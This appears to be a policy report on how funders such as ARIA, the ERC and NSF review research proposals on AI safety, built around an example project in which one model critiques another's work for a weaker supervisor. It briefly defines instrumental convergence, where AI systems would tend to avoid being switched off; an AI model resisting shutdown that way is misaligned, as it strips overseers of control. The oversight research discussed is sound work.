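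ARIA requires at least three expert reviewers for a full proposal, in addition to the programme director. At least two reviewers must come from outside the agency, and at least one reviewer must be based in the UK. For the short concept paper that comes first, the programme director and one outside reviewer are enough. The experts score the parts of a proposal that ARIA sends them, but they can't reject it.

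### Close specialists and distant experts

In the example proposal, a second copy of the strong model looks for faults in the first copy's work. A reviewer who has run similar experiments may know that two copies of a model can overlook the same mistakes, and may suggest a different model as the critic, which few outsiders would think of.

But the same specialist may accept too easily that an experiment on a small gap in ability reveals something about a much larger one, because much of the field's work depends on that assumption. The specialist may also be developing a competing method. A statistician from outside the field would probably question the extrapolation at once, but might also dismiss the project as science fiction.

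Two large studies of medical research show how a reviewer's closeness to a subject affects funding decisions. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a real grant competition at a leading American research university as an experiment. They randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 researchers, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. The reviewers did not know who had written the proposals.

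Boudreau and colleagues measured intellectual distance by comparing the medical keywords of each proposal with those of the reviewer's own publications. They measured novelty by looking for keyword combinations that had not appeared in earlier research. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise and to highly novel ones. One plausible explanation is that experts notice more faults in work they understand well. Self-interest did not appear to explain the pattern.

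Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied more than 90,000 applications to the US National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had recently cited the applicant's work. Permanent panel members had more influence than temporary ones, so she could compare applicants who had the same number of close reviewers on the panel but different numbers of permanent members among them.

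Li judged the quality of each application, including those the agency had rejected, by what the applicant later published on the same subject and how often other scientists cited it. She found that close reviewers favoured work in their own area but were also better at telling good projects from bad ones. Their knowledge slightly outweighed their bias, and she estimated that excluding them would lower the quality of the funded research by 2 or 3 per cent.

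Close reviewers were harsher in one study and kinder in the other, but the studies differed in design. Boudreau and colleagues hid the applicants' names and measured closeness by subject, while Li's reviewers knew who the applicants were and had often cited their work. Experts may be strict about ideas in their own field but generous to colleagues whose work they respect. If so, hiding the names might remove some of the favouritism without losing the expertise. This would be hard to do at the ERC, where the panel also assesses the applicant's ability.

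Neither study included research on dangers from future technology. Li could check reviewers' judgements against later publications, but a paper on supervising superhuman AI might attract hundreds of citations and still be wrong about such systems. If reviewers who work on AI safety share a mistaken assumption, the researchers who cite the funded work may share it too. Her result is therefore better evidence of whether specialists can recognise a competent experiment than of whether they can judge its relevance to a future system.

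For the example proposal, a mix of reviewers seems best, provided the funder asks them different questions. A specialist can judge whether the experiment will work and whether a better one exists, while someone from another field can judge how far the conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The penalty for novelty is harder to avoid, because a reviewer from further outside the field may dislike an unfamiliar idea just as much as a specialist does.

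### How far AI researchers disagree

Computer scientists disagree widely about AGI and about catastrophes that AI might cause. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, surveyed 475 people for its *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. Of the respondents, 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. The question covered only one route to AGI, so they did not necessarily think AGI impossible or harmless.

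In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, 78 per cent of whom agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". Yet only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off.

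The least worried experts in Field's survey were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Field concludes that advocates of AI safety should explain their terms better. That may help, but the lack of worry could also explain the unfamiliarity, since people who dismiss a subject seldom read much about it. Either way, applicants should not assume that a professor of machine learning knows the vocabulary of alignment research.

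A larger survey from late 2023 shows how much the wording matters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences and journals. The share who gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction ranged from 38 to 51 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. Someone who put the chance at 1 per cent would not be counted in that share but could easily agree with Field's statement that researchers should be concerned.

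All three surveys also relied on people who chose to answer, and AI has advanced a great deal since. The results roughly show how opinion varied among possible reviewers, but they don't measure what reviewers believe today.

Suppose a funder draws a panel of four at random from a large pool of AI researchers, and a share *p* of the pool takes the hazard seriously. The chance that nobody on the panel does is

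(1 − p)⁴

If half the pool takes the hazard seriously, this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or about 6 per cent. The number of reviewers makes a large difference:

| Share of the pool that takes the hazard seriously | Chance of no such person among 2 reviewers | Among 4 | Among 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 49% | 24% | 3% |
| 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 9% | 1% | Almost 0% |

NSF now accepts two reviews, whereas its usual range in 2023 went up to ten. A single sympathetic reviewer may not be enough. If half the pool takes the hazard seriously, a randomly chosen panel of four has only a 31 per cent chance of including three or more people who do.

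An ERC panel for all of computer science probably comes closest to a cross-section of the field, though no funder picks reviewers at random. NSF and EPSRC staff match reviewers to the topic, so a proposal on alignment is more likely to reach people who already work on it. These reviewers will usually take the danger seriously, because people who don't are less likely to choose the subject.

A specialised funder has the opposite problem. If 90 per cent of the people it might invite share its concern about future AI, about 66 per cent of its four-person panels (0.9⁴) will have no sceptic. Such a panel may overlook a weak inference from the experiment to the future system because every member has made the same inference before.

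People who doubt a hazard can still judge an experiment about it. EPSRC or NSF staff choosing reviewers could look for sceptics who are willing to assess the experiment on its own terms, and avoid those who would reject any proposal on the subject.

### Conflicts of interest and private money

The funders have fairly similar rules for personal conflicts of interest. At the ERC, panel members who helped prepare a proposal must leave the panel considering it. They may also have to leave if the proposal names them as team members, paid visitors or advisers. EPSRC panel members declare their conflicts and leave the room for the discussion, according to EPSRC's *Evolving and upholding fairness in peer review*. If an ARIA programme director has a conflict, another director takes over the evaluation and the first cannot see the proposal.

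Conflict-of-interest rules work best when a funder can easily find another qualified reviewer. In AI alignment, many of the people who understand a proposal have worked with the applicant, shared an employer with them or received money from the same donor. Suppose 40 researchers know the method in the example proposal well, and 30 of them have had grants from one large philanthropic funder. If that funder also supports the applicant, a strict ban on financial ties would leave only ten reviewers. If Li's result holds in this field, losing the other researchers' expertise could harm the review more than their bias would.

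NSF managed the reviews for its AI safety programme and decided which proposals to fund. Its partner Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, equal to a quarter of the $20 million that NSF planned to award. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, an associated foundation, could observe the review process and read the reviews without the reviewers' names. They also received information from the projects' annual and final reports. NSF barred their employees from taking part in any proposal.

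Hiding reviewers' names protects those who may later want a grant from Open Philanthropy. They can criticise an applicant it already supports, or the whole line of research, with less fear of the consequences. The protection is imperfect in a small field, where a favourite argument or a familiar complaint may identify the reviewer.

The donors may have had more influence before anyone applied. NSF described the programme as building on the joint goals of all three organisations, so the choice of subject reflected the donors' interests as well as NSF's. A donor that helps choose the subject of a call can influence what gets funded without voting on individual proposals. But the call was public, and its requirement for rigorous evidence of safety would be hard to describe as a private agenda.

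AI companies have a more direct interest in the Alignment Project. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million, about a fifth, and AISI also names Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the project's partners. All four sell AI models or the computing power to run them. AISI did not state in its announcement whether the companies had any say in the selection.

For the example proposal, the companies' interests mostly match the public's, because both would benefit from a cheap way to find errors in the work of very capable models. A harder case would be a study that might show that one company's models are too hard to supervise and that it should delay their release. A reviewer employed by that company would have an obvious conflict of interest, and an academic who depends on it for access to models might have one too.

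AISI could answer most of these doubts by publishing its reviewers' names and affiliations after each round and stating what its funders may see and decide. The ERC already publishes its panel members' names without revealing who reviewed which proposal.

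## Feasibility at the European Research Council

The questions a funder asks its reviewers can matter as much as who the reviewers are. A computer scientist who doubts that AI will ever become more capable than its supervisors might reject the example proposal if the European Research Council (ERC) asks whether it is feasible, but support it if the ERC asks whether the idea is original. The ERC has changed these questions three times since its 2023 competitions. Panels used to judge feasibility from the start, but they now leave most of that judgement to the second of two steps, after they have rejected many proposals.

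### How the questions changed

The European Research Council (ERC) publishes its rules in an annual work programme. In the 2023 programme, it told panels to look at a project's "ground-breaking nature, ambition, and feasibility", and broke this down into more detailed questions. One was to what extent the research was "high risk-high gain", which the ERC defined as having a very large payoff if the project succeeded but a high risk of missing some of its aims. Another was to what extent the "outlined scientific approach" was feasible. Panels had to answer the feasibility question from a five-page summary alone, taking the project's riskiness into account.

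"Risk" here meant the chance that the research would disappoint, not the danger of a technology. The two are easy to confuse in a proposal about future AI. A reviewer who thinks that superhuman AI will never arrive might call the example proposal high-risk for that reason, and under the 2023 rules the label would have counted in its favour. But the experiment itself is not especially risky, and the reviewer actually doubts the gain.

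The ERC dropped the question about high risk and high gain for the 2024 competitions. Its president, Maria Leptin, called the phrase "potentially confusing and problematic" in *Evaluation of research proposals*. She argued that frontier research may always miss its aims because nobody can predict the results. But a researcher with promising early data may have a fairly high chance of success with ground-breaking work, and a panel looking for risk could hold this against the project. At a webinar covered by Research Professional News, Angela Liberatore, who headed the ERC department that manages evaluations, gave the simpler reason that the relationship between high risk and high gain is sometimes "very difficult to determine".

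The ERC removed a question about new methods at the same time. Leptin argued that a researcher can solve an old problem with an existing method, or invent a new method and use it on something trivial.

The European Research Council kept feasibility as part of its main criterion in the 2024 reform and still wanted panels to consider it at the first step. Panels now had to weigh it against the project's "ground-breaking nature and ambition" instead of its riskiness. This made it safer for the team in the example to run a small version of the experiment before applying and to report that it had worked.

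The larger change came with the 2026 competitions. In June 2025, the European Research Council's *Changes to the 2026 and 2027 Work Programmes* announced that panels would no longer assess feasibility at Step 1. The *ERC Work Programme 2026* also removed the word "feasibility" from the main criterion, which left only "the ground-breaking nature and ambition of the research project".

Leptin (2025), in *Changes to the ERC evaluation procedures*, gave two reasons. Panel members had complained that they could not judge feasibility at Step 1 because they did not see applicants' detailed methods until Step 2. She also thought that discussing feasibility often made panels too conservative, so they rejected risky and possibly ground-breaking projects too early.

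Some panel members disliked the change. One objection was that important problems are easy to think of, and that the hard part is finding a good way to solve them. Leptin conceded that a mathematician might pick a famous unproven theorem and promise to prove it without saying how. But she thought really good ideas were rarer than the objection implied, and said the good idea is often a way of solving a known problem. Applicants would therefore still have to describe their overall approach at Step 1. Panels would consider practical details later, such as whether a survey contains the right questions or a ship is available for an expedition.

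For 2027, the ERC kept the main criterion unchanged, but panels at Step 1 now also have to consider whether the approach is "scientifically convincing". The ERC's list of what is new in 2027 does not include this addition. It may be a concession to the panel members who feared getting many proposals that posed good problems but offered no solutions.

| Competition | Qualities that the ERC looks for in a project | Step 1 questions about risk or method |
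|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Ground-breaking nature, ambition and feasibility | Is the research "high risk-high gain"? Is the approach feasible, given that risk? |
| 2024 | Ground-breaking nature, ambition and feasibility | Is the approach feasible, given how ground-breaking and ambitious the project is? |
| 2026 | Ground-breaking nature and ambition | None |
| 2027 | Ground-breaking nature and ambition | Is the approach "scientifically convincing"? |

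Another change of wording attracted less attention. In 2023 and 2024 the ERC wanted research on "important challenges", and since 2026 it has wanted research on "important scientific questions". A sceptic might deny that keeping a superhuman AI under control, though clearly a challenge, is a scientific question. But how fast supervision gets worse as the supervisor falls behind the system it supervises is a scientific question even if AI never improves.

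The ERC still lists "ground-breaking, high-risk, and ambitious frontier research" among the things it exists to fund. Its new ERC Plus Grant offers up to €7 million over as many as seven years for projects too large or too risky for a regular grant. The ERC expects to award only about 30 of these a year across all fields, and an applicant would have trouble showing that a €1 million project needed one.

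### The two steps in 2027

Applicants submit the whole proposal at once, but the panel reads it in two stages. Part I is five pages long and covers the current state of knowledge, the scientific question, the project's objectives and the overall approach. Leptin reports that some panel members wanted to cut it to two pages to reduce their reading, while others feared that more unrealistic projects would then get through. The ERC kept the five pages to give applicants room to explain themselves. The longer format probably helps applicants with unfamiliar subjects most, since they have to explain the problem before proposing a solution.

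At Step 1, panel members read Part I together with up to four pages on the applicant's career and achievements. They have two questions to answer about the project:

- "To what extent does the research address important scientific questions?"
- How ambitious are the objectives, how far will the project advance knowledge, and "is the proposed approach scientifically convincing?"

They also judge the applicant, including whether he or she has the expertise "to successfully execute the project". Step 1 therefore keeps part of the old feasibility test, but applies it to the person. A team that has run supervision experiments will meet this requirement more easily than a philosopher who has only written about them.

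Each reader gives the project a mark from 1 to 5. Until the 2024 reform, readers marked the applicant on the same scale, and some panels added the two marks together for their first ranking. A famous professor with a mediocre project (5 + 3) could tie with a little-known researcher with a brilliant one (3 + 5). Now only the project gets a numerical mark, and Leptin wants panel members to decide on the project before they consider the applicant. This should help newcomers to AI alignment, whom a panel of computer scientists may not have heard of.

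The panel then meets. It no longer has to discuss every proposal, only those with at least one mark above 3.5 and any others that a member asks to discuss. The ERC tested this cut-off on its records of 23,459 proposals from 2021 to 2024. Only 34 reached Step 2 without a mark above 3.5, and none of those won a grant.

Leptin gives an example to explain why the ERC did not use the average mark. Three readers who all give 3.5 produce the same average as three who give 4, 4.5 and 2. In the first case nobody thinks the project is excellent, but in the second case two readers do and one dislikes it, which makes it worth arguing about. She adds that some people think proposals that divide reviewers are more likely to lead to breakthroughs.

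The rule suits speculative proposals, because one enthusiast is enough to get a hearing. Suppose that 30 per cent of the possible readers would give the example proposal a 4 or more, that the others would give it 3.5 or less, and that the ERC picks the readers at random. With three readers, the chance that at least one of them is an enthusiast is

1 − 0.7³ = 0.657

or about 66 per cent. With four readers it would be 76 per cent. The ERC used to have four readers for each proposal and went down to three to reduce the workload, so it gave divisive proposals a guaranteed hearing and then made it somewhat harder for them to qualify.

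Proposals that need expertise from more than one panel are an exception and can still have more than three readers. The example proposal could qualify, as it combines machine learning with the psychology of judgement. But Liberatore said at the 2023 webinar that cross-panel proposals did worse than others at the first step. These proposals may have been weaker, or each panel may have thought that the interesting part belonged to the other. She advised such applicants to be very explicit about why the project matters.

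After the discussion, the panel ranks the proposals and invites the applicants behind the best ones, up to 44 per panel, to Step 2. These proposals get an A, as do excellent ones that miss the cut. Weaker proposals get a B or a C. Researchers who got a B or a C at Step 1 of the 2026 Starting or Consolidator competitions cannot apply for any of the ERC's main grants in 2027, while those who got an A but were not invited can. If a panel gives the example proposal a B because it finds superhuman AI far-fetched, and the ERC keeps this rule, the team will have to sit out a year, during which AI models may change substantially.

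At Step 2, the panel reads the whole proposal, with help from outside specialists, and interviews the applicant. Part II has seven pages, half as many as before 2026, for the methods, work plan, risks and contingency plans. The budget has its own section. The panel answers the Step 1 questions again and also considers whether the methods and working arrangements are "appropriate to achieve the goals of the project", and whether the timescales and resources are "adequate and properly justified". These two added questions now cover most of the old feasibility test.

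Applicants' odds are much better at this stage. The ERC expects to award 296 Consolidator Grants in 2027. If all 28 panels invited the maximum of 44 applicants, about one in four of the 1,232 invited would succeed, and the odds would be better if some panels invited fewer.

### What a convincing approach means for future AI

Leptin said Part I should show whether "this is a great idea" that "would be worth pursuing", and Part II whether the applicant can realistically pursue it. For most projects the division is clear enough. For example, an oceanographer explains in Part I why samples from a certain trench would settle a dispute about deep-sea life, and shows in Part II that a ship can reach the trench.

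In the example proposal, the models, computing power and reference answers correspond to the ship. All of this belongs in Part II, and a reviewer at Step 1 should not reject the project because a company might withdraw one of the models.

The main doubt about the proposal is whether experiments on today's models reveal anything about far more capable ones. This is an objection to the overall approach, so a panel can raise it at Step 1 under the 2027 rules. Under the 2026 rules, the panel had no question that clearly covered it. Part I still had to describe the approach, though, and a reviewer could have raised the objection by questioning whether the project would advance knowledge.

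Postponing the assessment of feasibility therefore helps research on hypothetical hazards less than it helps an ambitious expedition. It removes practical objections, which the team in the example could answer fairly easily, and leaves the one that is hardest for them to answer. "Convincing" is still a better criterion for the team than "feasible", which invites reviewers to ask whether the team can make superhuman AI safe within three years, which it can't do. The new wording invites them to ask whether the reasoning from experiment to conclusion holds up, a fair question that the team can prepare for.

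Panels may not observe the distinction. A reviewer who thinks a project is impossible is unlikely to find its approach convincing, and the ERC lets each panel decide how much practical doubts should count when judging whether an approach is convincing.

### Novelty and selection at the ERC

ERC panels may not have chosen much high-risk research even when the ERC explicitly asked them for it. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022) studied this question in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, using data the ERC provided. Because they could not directly measure how risky an applicant's research was, they measured how novel the applicant's publications were, assuming that people who had often done unusual work had also taken more risks.

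Applicants with a history of novel work were less likely to win a grant than other applicants, and the penalty was largest for people early in their careers. The penalty also held among applicants whose past work included what the study counts as high-gain publications, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A new study of the European Research Council* (2022). It may therefore not be fully explained by the possibility that novel work often fails and leaves applicants with weaker records.

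Veugelers and colleagues also examined whether winning a grant makes researchers bolder. Using difference-in-differences, they compared the change in winners' work after the competition with the change in unsuccessful applicants' work over the same period. They found no significant effect for established researchers. Early-career winners became more likely to do novel research, but only compared with applicants who had failed at the second step.

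In the journal version, published three years later as *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2025) attribute part of this effect to unsuccessful applicants, some of whom cut back on highly novel work after their rejection. This can look like an effect of the grant. Suppose that 10 per cent of each group's papers are highly novel before the competition, and that the share then rises to 12 per cent among winners and falls to 8 per cent among losers. The method would show an effect of four percentage points, although the winners' share rose by only two. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that the losers had learned that novelty is not rewarded.

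If they are right, a young computer scientist who fails to win ERC funding for an unusual idea about supervising future AI may go back to making image classifiers slightly more accurate, leaving the next panel with one fewer unusual proposal to consider.

The study measured the novelty of what applicants had already published, but the panels also had a new proposal to judge. An applicant with an unconventional record may submit a cautious project, or the reverse. Novel research is also not the same as research on a hypothetical hazard. The example proposal combines fairly standard experiments with an unusual reason for doing them, and the applicants might have conventional records. The 2025 title uses "novel" where the 2022 title used "risky", and "novel" more accurately describes what the study measured.

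The study's data are also too old to show how panels have behaved since the ERC changed its questions. Science|Business' *Funder has not lived up to its aim to back “high risk” proposals* describes the study as an analysis of early grants. According to the same article, Veugelers and colleagues also argue that panels take short cuts because they have so many proposals to read. Hurried reviewers probably find familiar kinds of project easier to trust.

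Other evidence also suggests that reviewers penalise novelty. *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science* (2021) covers all applications to a large Swiss research programme. Novel scientists were more likely to apply, but reviewers gave them lower ratings on average and they were less likely to win funding. The American experiment by Boudreau and colleagues found a penalty for novelty in the proposals themselves. This fills the main gap in the ERC study, but only for medical research. The ERC's panels probably penalise novelty to some extent too.

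The ERC knew of the criticism, some of which came from Reinhilde Veugelers, who had served on its Scientific Council from 2013 to 2018. Leptin lists the 2022 working paper among the background material for the 2024 reform. Her reasons for dropping "high-risk, high-gain" concern the phrase itself, which she thought unhelpful to panels. When she later argued for postponing the assessment of feasibility, she came closer to the criticism by accepting that panels can be too cautious. But she blamed one of the panels' questions, and if hurried readers prefer familiar work whatever they are asked, changing the question will not help much. The reduction in the number of readers and discussions may help more, if panel members spend the time they save on the remaining proposals.

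### The example proposal under the old and new rules

If the team had applied in 2023, its summary would have said that AI may one day be far more capable than the people supervising it, and that the team had a method for closing the gap. At Step 1, a reviewer who doubted that AI would become so capable could have objected that the challenge was unimportant, that the gain would be small because there would never be such a system to supervise, or that the approach was infeasible because the team had no such system to test it on. The third objection would have been hard to answer because the details of the experiment were in the fourteen-page scientific proposal, which panels did not assess until Step 2.

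A sympathetic reader could have answered the same questions in the team's favour. The benefit of a method that worked on superhuman AI would be enormous, and the ERC had explicitly allowed for failure. Under the 2023 rules, whether the proposal passed Step 1 depended heavily on which of these readers it got and how famous the applicant was.

In 2027 the team should begin with a question worth answering even if AI stops improving, such as how an assisted supervisor's accuracy changes as the gap in ability grows. A reader who expects nothing from AGI can then still agree that the question is important. The ERC's refusal to judge proposals by their economic or social impact, which Leptin defends as a protection for curiosity-driven research, should also help. Under that policy, a panel has no official reason to reject a project because the disaster it aims to prevent is unlikely, though the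 team also cannot expect extra credit for trying to prevent it.

The ERC's demand for ambition makes it harder to choose an opening than it would be with other funders. A panel might see the version about today's AI as useful engineering rather than frontier research. The version about AGI is ambitious enough but goes beyond what the experiment can support. The version about a growing gap is probably the best choice here too.

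To make the approach convincing, the team has to address the extrapolation in Part I, which it could do by testing it. It would measure how much of the gap the method closes with two supervisors, then use the results to predict what will happen with a third, weaker supervisor before running that test. If the method closes 70 per cent of a 20-point gap and 67 per cent of a 30-point gap, a straight line through the two results predicts about 64 per cent for a 40-point gap. A result of 60 per cent would be close to the prediction, while 20 per cent would show that the trend had broken down. Success would show a sceptical reader that the team knows where its argument is weakest and has a way of testing it, although it would not prove that the trend continues all the way to superhuman AI.

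At Step 2, more expert readers raise more practical doubts. If an outside specialist objects that the two copies of the model may share blind spots, the applicant can answer at the interview, the team's first chance to reply to an objection in person.

The panel will probably also ask which models the team intends to use. For the Consolidator competition that closes in January 2027, the ERC plans to announce the final results in December 2027 and sign the grant agreements by April 2028. The strongest models available when the team wrote its proposal will be more than a year old before the project starts, and a three-year project will run until about 2031. Part II should therefore specify how large a gap between model and supervisor each experiment needs, and leave the choice of models until later. Reviewers who want to know exactly what they are funding might find this vague, but a detailed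 plan for a model that has since been retired would be worse.

The ERC also requires the panel to accept or reject the proposal as a whole. The panel can recommend a smaller budget if it thinks the team has asked for too much, but it cannot fund an experiment it admires and strike out an overblown claim about superhuman AI. The team therefore has to remove any such claim before submitting the proposal.

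## The US National Science Foundation's requirement for tests on working systems

NSF announced an AI safety programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023. Every applicant had to explain at the start how they would test their methods. For projects above $800,000, the tests had to include experiments on a working system that learns from data, or NSF would return the proposal without review. The ERC, by contrast, now leaves most practical questions until its panels have picked the best ideas.

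A team studying AI that nobody had built could meet the requirement for tests on working systems by testing a stand-in, because the tested system did not have to be the dangerous one.

### The programme

NSF planned to spend $10 million in each of two fiscal years. Foundation Projects could cost up to $800,000 and last three years, while Synergy Projects could cost up to $1.5 million and last four. NSF expected to fund at most five of the smaller projects and four of the larger ones at each deadline, which at full size would have used up the year's budget exactly:

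(5 × $0.8 million) + (4 × $1.5 million) = $10 million

Open Philanthropy classed its $5 million contribution as work on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". NSF's goal was more general. It would consider the programme a success if developers of future learning systems could explain informally why their systems were safe in unpredictable surroundings, and support that explanation with rigorous evidence.

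NSF ruled out several kinds of project. Making a tumour scanner more accurate did not qualify as safety research. Projects that applied existing machine-learning methods had to address issues such as rare events or changing conditions. NSF also excluded research on defending systems against adversaries. A project on self-driving cars that misread snow-covered stop signs was eligible, but one on cars misled by stickers that vandals had put on the signs was not.

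The example proposal would have met that condition, because the danger it deals with comes from the system itself and not from an outside attacker.

### Four compulsory sections

NSF judges all proposals by two standing criteria, intellectual merit (the potential to advance knowledge) and broader impacts (the potential to benefit society). For each, reviewers consider the originality of the idea, the soundness of the plan, and the team's qualifications and resources. A proposal has to do well on both.

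The second criterion, broader impacts, allows a team to argue that its work might prevent a disaster, an argument that carries no official weight at the ERC. But in a survey for the National Science Board's *Merit Review For a Changing Landscape* (2025), only 53 per cent of respondents thought broader impacts was clear, compared with 96 per cent for intellectual merit. The board, which sets NSF's policies, also found that many people regard broader impacts as the less important of the two. A team that relies on the size of the catastrophe may therefore not win over its reviewers.

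NSF required every proposal to its AI safety programme to include four additional sections under set headings. It returned proposals that were missing any of the four, and reviewers judged these sections in addition to applying NSF's usual criteria.

| Section | What NSF wanted | What the example team could write |
|---|---|---|
| Components | The learning parts of the system, and why they suit it | A strong model that solves problems, a second copy that looks for faults, and a weak supervisor |
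| Rationale | A plain-language account of what safety means here, and why it is critical | The supervisor should rarely accept a wrong solution, because people will act on it |
| Safety Plan | The conditions under which the system is safe, and a technique for establishing how safe it is | Problems in programming and law, gaps in ability no larger than those tested, and scoring against reliable answers |
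| Validation | Simulation, prototyping and integration with actual systems, which could be small | The main experiment, repeated with weaker and weaker supervisors |

The Safety Plan would have been the hardest section for the team to write. The plan has to state the conditions under which the team's method works, but the team cannot test the method on a much more capable future model. The team could promise to measure how quickly the method gets worse as the gap in capability grows, but it could not honestly promise that the method would keep working.

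NSF also wanted mathematical definitions of safety to take account of error. Suppose the supervisor judges 400 solutions with the team's method and gets 80 per cent right. The standard error, a measure of how much the result would vary by chance between repeated experiments, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 400) = 0.02

The usual 95 per cent margin is about twice that, or 4 percentage points either way. If the unaided supervisor scores exactly 60 per cent and the experts exactly 90, the method has closed between 16 and 24 points of the 30-point gap, or 53 to 80 per cent of it. Those two scores are also uncertain, so the true range is wider. Reporting only that the method "closes two thirds of the gap" would overstate the precision of the result.

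### Which projects the rule excluded

At about $1 million, the example proposal would have been a Synergy Project, which had to meet the strictest rule. It would have met that rule because the call covered general-purpose models like the one in the team's experiment. Cutting the budget below $800,000 would have helped the team little, because smaller projects also needed a plan for validation on actual systems.

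A purely theoretical project would have had more trouble. If a mathematician had asked for $900,000 to work out when an AI that can rewrite its own code would keep its original goals, NSF would have returned the proposal if it lacked an experiment on an actual system, however good the mathematics. At $700,000, the same proposal might have reached the reviewers, but only with a Validation section for them to judge.

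The mathematician could add a small program that learns a simple game and edits its own code. This would probably satisfy the wording of the NSF's testing requirement, though a reviewer might question the game's relevance to the theorem. ARIA would have been a more natural place to apply, since its first Safeguarded AI call was for theory.

NSF has good reason for its rule, because an experiment can reveal where real systems break the assumptions behind a proof. In *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) describe dependence on such assumptions as a common weakness of formal guarantees. Their report came out of a meeting of the programme's grant holders and other researchers in Philadelphia in February 2025.

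But the rule is crude. It only establishes whether a proposal contains an experiment, so reviewers must still decide whether the experiment is informative. It also favours research on dangers that already have a convenient test system. In 2023, robotics laboratories had plenty of these systems, while researchers worried about self-modifying AI had very few.

### What NSF paid for

NSF made 11 awards worth $10.9 million in the first round, two more awards than it had planned. At least three must have been Synergy Projects, because 11 Foundation Projects could have totaled at most $8.8 million, and replacing one with a Synergy Project could add at most $0.7 million. The table groups the awards by the system studied, based on NSF's short published summaries. A few could fit into more than one group.

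| System studied | Awards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles and other autonomous machines | 5 | Rare but realistic traffic scenarios that make self-driving software fail |
| Learning methods for many kinds of system | 3 | Detecting data unlike anything in a model's training |
| Generative AI | 2 | Theoretical assurances for systems like ChatGPT |
| Electric power systems | 1 | Stress tests for rare or unexpected events |

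The two projects on generative AI relate most closely to concerns about highly capable general AI. Researchers at Harvard set out to develop mathematical assurances that generative AI systems will behave as intended, and theirs is the only title that refers to the "long term". A team from UCLA and the University of Illinois planned to verify and enforce limits on AI that generates its output in sequence, as chatbots do. None of NSF's 11 summaries mentions AI more capable than people.

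The Harvard award also shows that theory could win, at least when it concerned a kind of system that already existed.

The second round seems to have been similar. One grant of $1,499,417, just under the limit, went to research on robots that learn from human demonstrations how to help older people at home, according to the University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place*. Another, described in CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, funds research that uses control theory and formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving that a system behaves as specified) to make autonomous systems safer. It runs until September 2027.

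Two awards are weak evidence alone, but Alur and colleagues report that most researchers funded in both rounds came from control theory, formal methods or cyber-physical systems (machines closely tied to software, such as cars and power grids). The workshop's organisers therefore also invited specialists in machine-learning theory and language models.

Open Philanthropy's interest in advanced AI thus had only a modest effect on what the programme funded. The testing rule may be one reason, and timing may be another, since NSF published the call only three months after ChatGPT's release. Robotics researchers were also used to specifying safe behaviour mathematically, which made the four sections easier for them to write. Finally, there may have been few applications for projects on very capable AI.

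Some of the work may still be useful for AI systems not yet built. For example, a method that detects unfamiliar data could alert the operators of a future model to situations the model was never trained for. But in its announcement, NSF promised systems tested "to ensure that unsafe behaviors will not arise when deployed", which is more than it had considered possible in its own call for proposals.

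### When a stand-in system is good evidence

Several of the funded projects relied on stand-ins. A team in Nebraska and Georgia planned to test its methods on F1Tenth, a set of small self-driving cars with a simulator, according to Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*. Small cars can be good evidence about large ones because engineers understand many of the differences. On a level road, for instance, the shortest braking distance is roughly

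speed² ÷ (2 × grip × gravity)

A small car with a tyre friction coefficient of 0.8 needs about 1.6 metres to stop from 5 metres per second. A full-sized car with the same coefficient, going five times as fast, needs 25 times the distance, or about 40 metres. Engineers can calculate this without crashing a large car. They have no such formula to predict whether the car's software will recognise a child in the rain, and an indoor test with a small car provides little evidence about that.

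Even some of the robotics research concerned technology that did not yet exist. A project at the University of Pennsylvania was to end with tests in a mock kitchen. One of its leaders, Dinesh Jayaraman, told the university's GRASP Lab that robots would probably contribute in real kitchens within ten years. But reviewers can easily picture how a household robot might fail, such as by dropping a pan, and the team can build the kitchen in advance.

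The harm a mistake causes depends on the setting as well as the system. Alur and colleagues give the example of a robot that spills water, which is less harmful in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance. A stand-in for the robot might reproduce the mistake perfectly and still give a poor idea of the harm.

The main question for the example proposal is whether the stand-in fails for the same reason the future system would. A student without legal training may accept a bad legal argument because they do not know the relevant law. An expert supervising a superhuman AI might accept a bad argument because nobody has ever worked out the right answer. The team's method could break the argument into steps that are easy to look up, which would help the student but not the expert. The experiment would be better evidence if it included problems where the supervisor could not look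 anything up and had to rely entirely on the exchange between the two models.

Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. If a method passes 400 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.75 per cent (3 ÷ 400) at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. Even then, the result holds only if later problems resemble the ones in the tests. Alur and colleagues warn that statistical guarantees can miss rare events and fail when conditions change. A much more capable model would be a very large change in conditions.

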